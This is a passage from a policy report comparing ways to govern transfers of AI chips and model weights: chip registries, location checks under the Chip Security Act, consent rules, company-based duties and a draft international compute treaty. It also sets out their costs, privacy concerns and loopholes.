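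Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, creates another gap. New York's 2025 text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law and SB 53 have no such provision. A company that bought a frontier model could distil it into a smaller one with similar abilities, using far fewer than 10^26 operations, and sell the smaller model. The original model's compute probably would not count, because the company would be training a separate model rather than modifying the original.

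The EU is better placed to cover these models. Its threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do. The FRONTIER Act would be less flexible. Its regulator would have to review the threshold every two years and account for efficiency gains, but could only raise it, not lower it, even if developers needed less and less compute to reach a dangerous ability.

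A lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, which is one reason some researchers would rather regulate the company than the model. But compute has a practical advantage for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. That advantage disappears when someone buys a finished model, because the buyer or a regulator can test the model before the sale.

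## Proposals for controls that apply at every transfer

A regulator can test a finished model before a sale only if it learns of the sale in time, and under most current laws it would not. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to track chips and models as they change hands. Depending on the proposal, regulators would track who owns each chip, where it is, who controls a large cluster or model, how much a company spends on AI, or what large clusters are used for.

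### A registry of chips

A registry gives each advanced chip an identity number when it is made and records each sale. *Ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes that a non-profit run the registry. Manufacturers would report each new chip, and buyers would have to confirm every later sale, since a seller could otherwise claim to have sold chips it still held. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy* would have BIS, the US export-control agency, run the registry, with more funding and possibly wider powers to track ownership abroad.

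*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a version in which owners would also have to report when they take chips out of service. Otherwise, an owner could write off working chips as scrap and sell them unrecorded.

A chip registry would show the regulator how many chips each company owns. If a company with one cluster of 100,000 H100s bought three more, as in the earlier example, the registry would list all 400,000 chips together, even though each cluster was just too small to report under Executive Order 14110. But a basic registry lists legal owners, so a share sale would not change any entry unless the registry also listed ultimate parents. Leases would not appear unless it also listed users, and a cloud company's users can change by the hour.

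Registry entries can also be false. The defendants in one smuggling case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels might have found nothing wrong, so a registry needs an electronic way to check a chip's identity.

Registries suit chips because chips are physical objects that come from few sources. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips in the sub-14-nanometre class, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a regulator could record new AI chips at the factory. Inspectors can also count the chips in a building and check the total against the registry to see if any are missing.

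A registry of models could record who is supposed to hold each one, which would help a regulator decide whom to hold responsible, but it could not show who else has the file. After a sale, the registry could list the buyer as the new holder while the seller kept a copy. An inspector who found one copy could not tell from it how many others exist. The registry could identify each model by a digital fingerprint calculated from the file, but changing a single weight would produce a different fingerprint.

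### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Location verification is meant to detect chips that leave an approved country. In the "ping" method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Several servers can narrow down the region but cannot identify the building or its owner.

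The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for advanced AI chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. They had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

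Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the Act in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data centre chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The department could accept any of four kinds:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
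- ping-based location checks
- another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips

Because the text covers in-country transfers, it could apply to old chips when they are resold. If a Malaysian company sold a cluster to another Malaysian company, the chips might need a security mechanism even if they were installed before the Act. The same sale in Ohio would not trigger the requirement, because the text does not direct the department to regulate chips inside the United States. The text also does not direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to chips. The department could waive the requirements if they burdened US competitiveness too much and other conditions were met.

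The department could keep a registry of exported chips that records each chip's location and current end user. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, argues that this registry should be compulsory. Rehman also wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

The March version that Rehman examined required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries. The June text is weaker on this point, since the rule "may include" that duty but does not have to.

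The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says that association member Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

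Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, known as neoclouds, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A program on each server sends operating data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who do not comply.

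Location checks miss any transfer in which the chips do not move. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location does not show who is using its computing power. Congress may address part of this gap through the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, which includes provisions against Chinese companies remotely using advanced chips overseas.

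Some proposals would have chips enforce the rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location to function. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* suggests limiting how useful a chip is in a restricted region or for a prohibited use. These proposals go beyond what the June text requires and would mainly affect future chips.

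### Consent to a change of control

Under a consent rule, a buyer would need a regulator's permission before taking control of a large cluster or frontier model, much as a buyer of a nuclear reactor does. In its application, the buyer could identify itself and its ultimate parent, and explain how it planned to use the cluster or model. The regulator could test the model, check the buyer's security and attach conditions to later uses. A weaker version would require only advance notice, which would give officials time to ask questions but no power to stop the deal.

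The rule's coverage would depend on how it defined control. If control meant legal title or a majority of shares, the rule would cover asset sales and share sales but not Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, because SpaceX still owns the site. The rule could count the right to use more than half of a large cluster for three months as control. It would then cover the Colossus lease, but not a developer that rented 40% of each of several clusters.

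A rule for models would need to depend on who receives a usable copy of the weights. New York's repealed buyer clause applied only if the seller gave up all its rights, so it did not cover licences. A consent rule that applied to copies could also cover licences, but it could not stop theft, and an open release has no single buyer to approve.

Requiring consent to transfers also would not restrain an owner, such as Google, that puts its own chips to a new use. A regulator worried about that would need to regulate how chips are used as well.

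### Duties attached to the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers instead of particular models. The law might cover a company once its annual spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. The company's duties could then apply to its activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff.

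One of their reasons is that training thresholds miss capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Such models also do better with more computing time to answer a question, which a training total leaves out. The total is also hard to define, because the law must specify whether to count failed runs or the computing used to generate training data.

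A company-based law would handle many transfers well because it could apply to a covered company's models whether the company trained, bought or licensed them. If one large developer sold a model to another, the buyer's existing duties could apply to it from the first day. The regulator would see the company's safety procedures and overall activities, though not necessarily each purchase.

The law would miss a buyer that spends too little on AI to be covered. The software company in the earlier example has never trained a model and might do hardly any AI research of its own, so it could escape the law unless the price of the model, or the cost of running it, counted as AI spending. If rent counted, Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, which costs $15 billion a year at the full rate, would probably be enough on its own for the law to cover Anthropic.

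Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten US companies produce frontier systems, and do not want company-based rules to be the only AI regulation. Their proposal suits those companies better than it suits a small firm that obtains a powerful model from one of them.

### International limits on holding compute

The strictest design is the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require member countries to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 was more than 6,000 times as high as the treaty's threshold.

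Governments would have 120 days to locate these clusters, move them where necessary and list them in a register. They would record each cluster's location, number of chips and network connections, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Governments would also have to give an international technical body at least 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, even within one country. The chips could not move until the body approved the transfer, and inspectors could watch the move. By default, the body would approve sales within or between member countries but refuse sales to countries outside the agreement.

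The draft also limits what anyone can do with the chips. It would require approval for training above 10^22 operations and ban training above 10^24. At optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the first threshold and about two years to reach the second. A lease or share sale might not count as a transfer of chips, but the new user or owner would face the same limits and the same inspectors.

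The draft accepts that governments cannot stop people from using model weights already released to the public. It would ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations, which the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform in about 42 minutes. Smaller changes, including some that remove safeguards, could stay below that limit.

The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly describes adoption as a bigger obstacle to building controls into hardware than technical feasibility.

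### Four transfers under the five designs

The table assumes that the cluster or model is large enough for each design to cover it.

| Design | Sale of a cluster | Share sale of its owner | Lease to a new user | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Records the new owner | Missed unless it lists ultimate parents | Missed unless it lists users | Missed |
| Location verification | Detects a move to another region | Missed | Missed | Missed |
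| Consent to a change of control | Covered | Covered if the rule includes indirect control | Covered if control includes use | Covers sales and licences if the rule includes copies; misses theft |
| Company-based duties | Covered if the buyer spends enough on AI | Covered if the law counts the group's spending | Covered if the tenant spends enough and rent counts | Covered if the recipient spends enough |
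| Draft international agreement | Needs approval | Probably no approval, but limits on use continue | Probably no approval, but limits on use continue | Copying not prevented; further training limited |

A regulator could combine these designs, using a registry to see that a company was assembling a large cluster and a consent rule to act before the next purchase. Location checks could help show whether the chips had stayed in the approved country. For weights, the most useful combination is probably requiring consent for sales and licences between known companies and limiting large-scale retraining.

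### Cost, delay and collateral

Reviewing every sale would slow ordinary business, and chips lose value quickly. At the 30% annual growth in computing power per dollar given earlier, a cluster worth $3 billion would lose about 1% of its value, or $30 million, over a 14-day notice period. If the review took 17 months, as New York's first decision on the North Tonawanda plant did, the cluster would lose about 31%.

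The seller can usually keep running the chips during the review, so the actual losses from waiting are smaller than these. Delay does more harm if the seller has no customers left or the buyer needs the chips immediately. A regulator could reduce the harm by exempting small sales, approving frequent buyers in advance and letting a sale proceed if officials miss a deadline.

Tracking alone should cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031. That figure excludes costs to chipmakers and their customers, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Act could impose new compliance costs on Nvidia.

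Lenders have a stronger objection, because the chips would lose value during a review. If a bank lent $2.1 billion against the $3 billion cluster and the borrower soon defaulted, the chips would be worth about $2.07 billion after a 17-month review, less than the loan even before interest. Banks that expected such delays would lend less or charge more, which would raise the cost of compute for companies that borrow to buy chips.

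A consent rule could let the bank take ownership without approval, as long as the chips stayed idle or the existing operator kept running them under the same conditions. Only the next buyer or user would need approval. The regulator could also approve several possible buyers when the bank made the loan, though a short list might bring fewer bids and a lower price.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

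Critics of the Chip Security Act worry that location checks could become spyware. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, replies that ping software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal the models or data on it. It adds that chip operators already collect more detailed information, such as power use and temperature.

That reply is convincing for a simple ping but less so for a registry of users, which could reveal a company's customers or show that a developer was preparing a large training run. The designs that cover leases therefore tend to collect the most sensitive information. Regulators could keep the records confidential, as US antitrust agencies do with merger filings, but someone could still leak or steal them.

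Foreign customers may also object to reporting to the US government or an American supplier. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises doubts about whether the Act would preserve global trust in US technology and whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions. If customers switched to chips from other countries, the United States would know less about where the world's compute is.

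### Entrenchment and splitting

A ban on transfers would favour the companies that already own the most compute. A newcomer that could neither build nor buy would have to rent from them or another owner. *The Closing Window* would accept some of this concentration. It suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and steering them towards cloud access, so that chips stay in a few large data centres that governments can track.

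Cloud access lets smaller companies use the chips, but it also leaves them dependent on the chips' owners, who may be able to end the contract at short notice, as SpaceX can with Anthropic. If transfers are unrestricted, though, the largest companies could entrench themselves by buying their smaller rivals' clusters. Requiring notice of transfers, or requiring consent that is normally granted for sales to new entrants, would avoid most of the harm of a ban.

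Any size threshold also gives companies a reason to divide their holdings. Counting all holdings under the same ultimate parent together would address division among subsidiaries, and the draft international agreement forbids splitting up clusters to avoid its rules. Independent companies that pool their chips are harder to identify. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that spreading a training run across sites takes more hardware in total, so a registry that covers most chips would be hard to evade this way. Older, unregistered chips would make the registry less effective.

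A lower threshold would leave less room for splitting, but it would also cover more ordinary sales and be harder to enforce. According to the paper on the draft agreement, governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. The paper gives detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and likely to be quite difficult below 100. A regulator could therefore require registration for small groups of chips and reserve consent for large clusters.

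### The case for leaving transfers free

Selling a data centre that officials have already reviewed may add no risk. When Equinix bought BT's Dublin sites, for example, officials would have had little to examine in a second review of the same power supply.

Reusing existing compute can also avoid new construction. If a rule had blocked the lease of Colossus 1, Anthropic might have looked for newly built capacity instead. But if SpaceX builds a replacement, the lease only delays the construction or moves it to another company.

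The argument is weaker for chips and models because the original review may not have covered their next use. A construction permit may cover power, water and noise but not whether a future tenant should train a frontier model. Similarly, a model's safety review may not cover the model after a buyer retrains it. Regulators could exempt buyers who keep the same use and accept the same conditions, as New York does with air permits.
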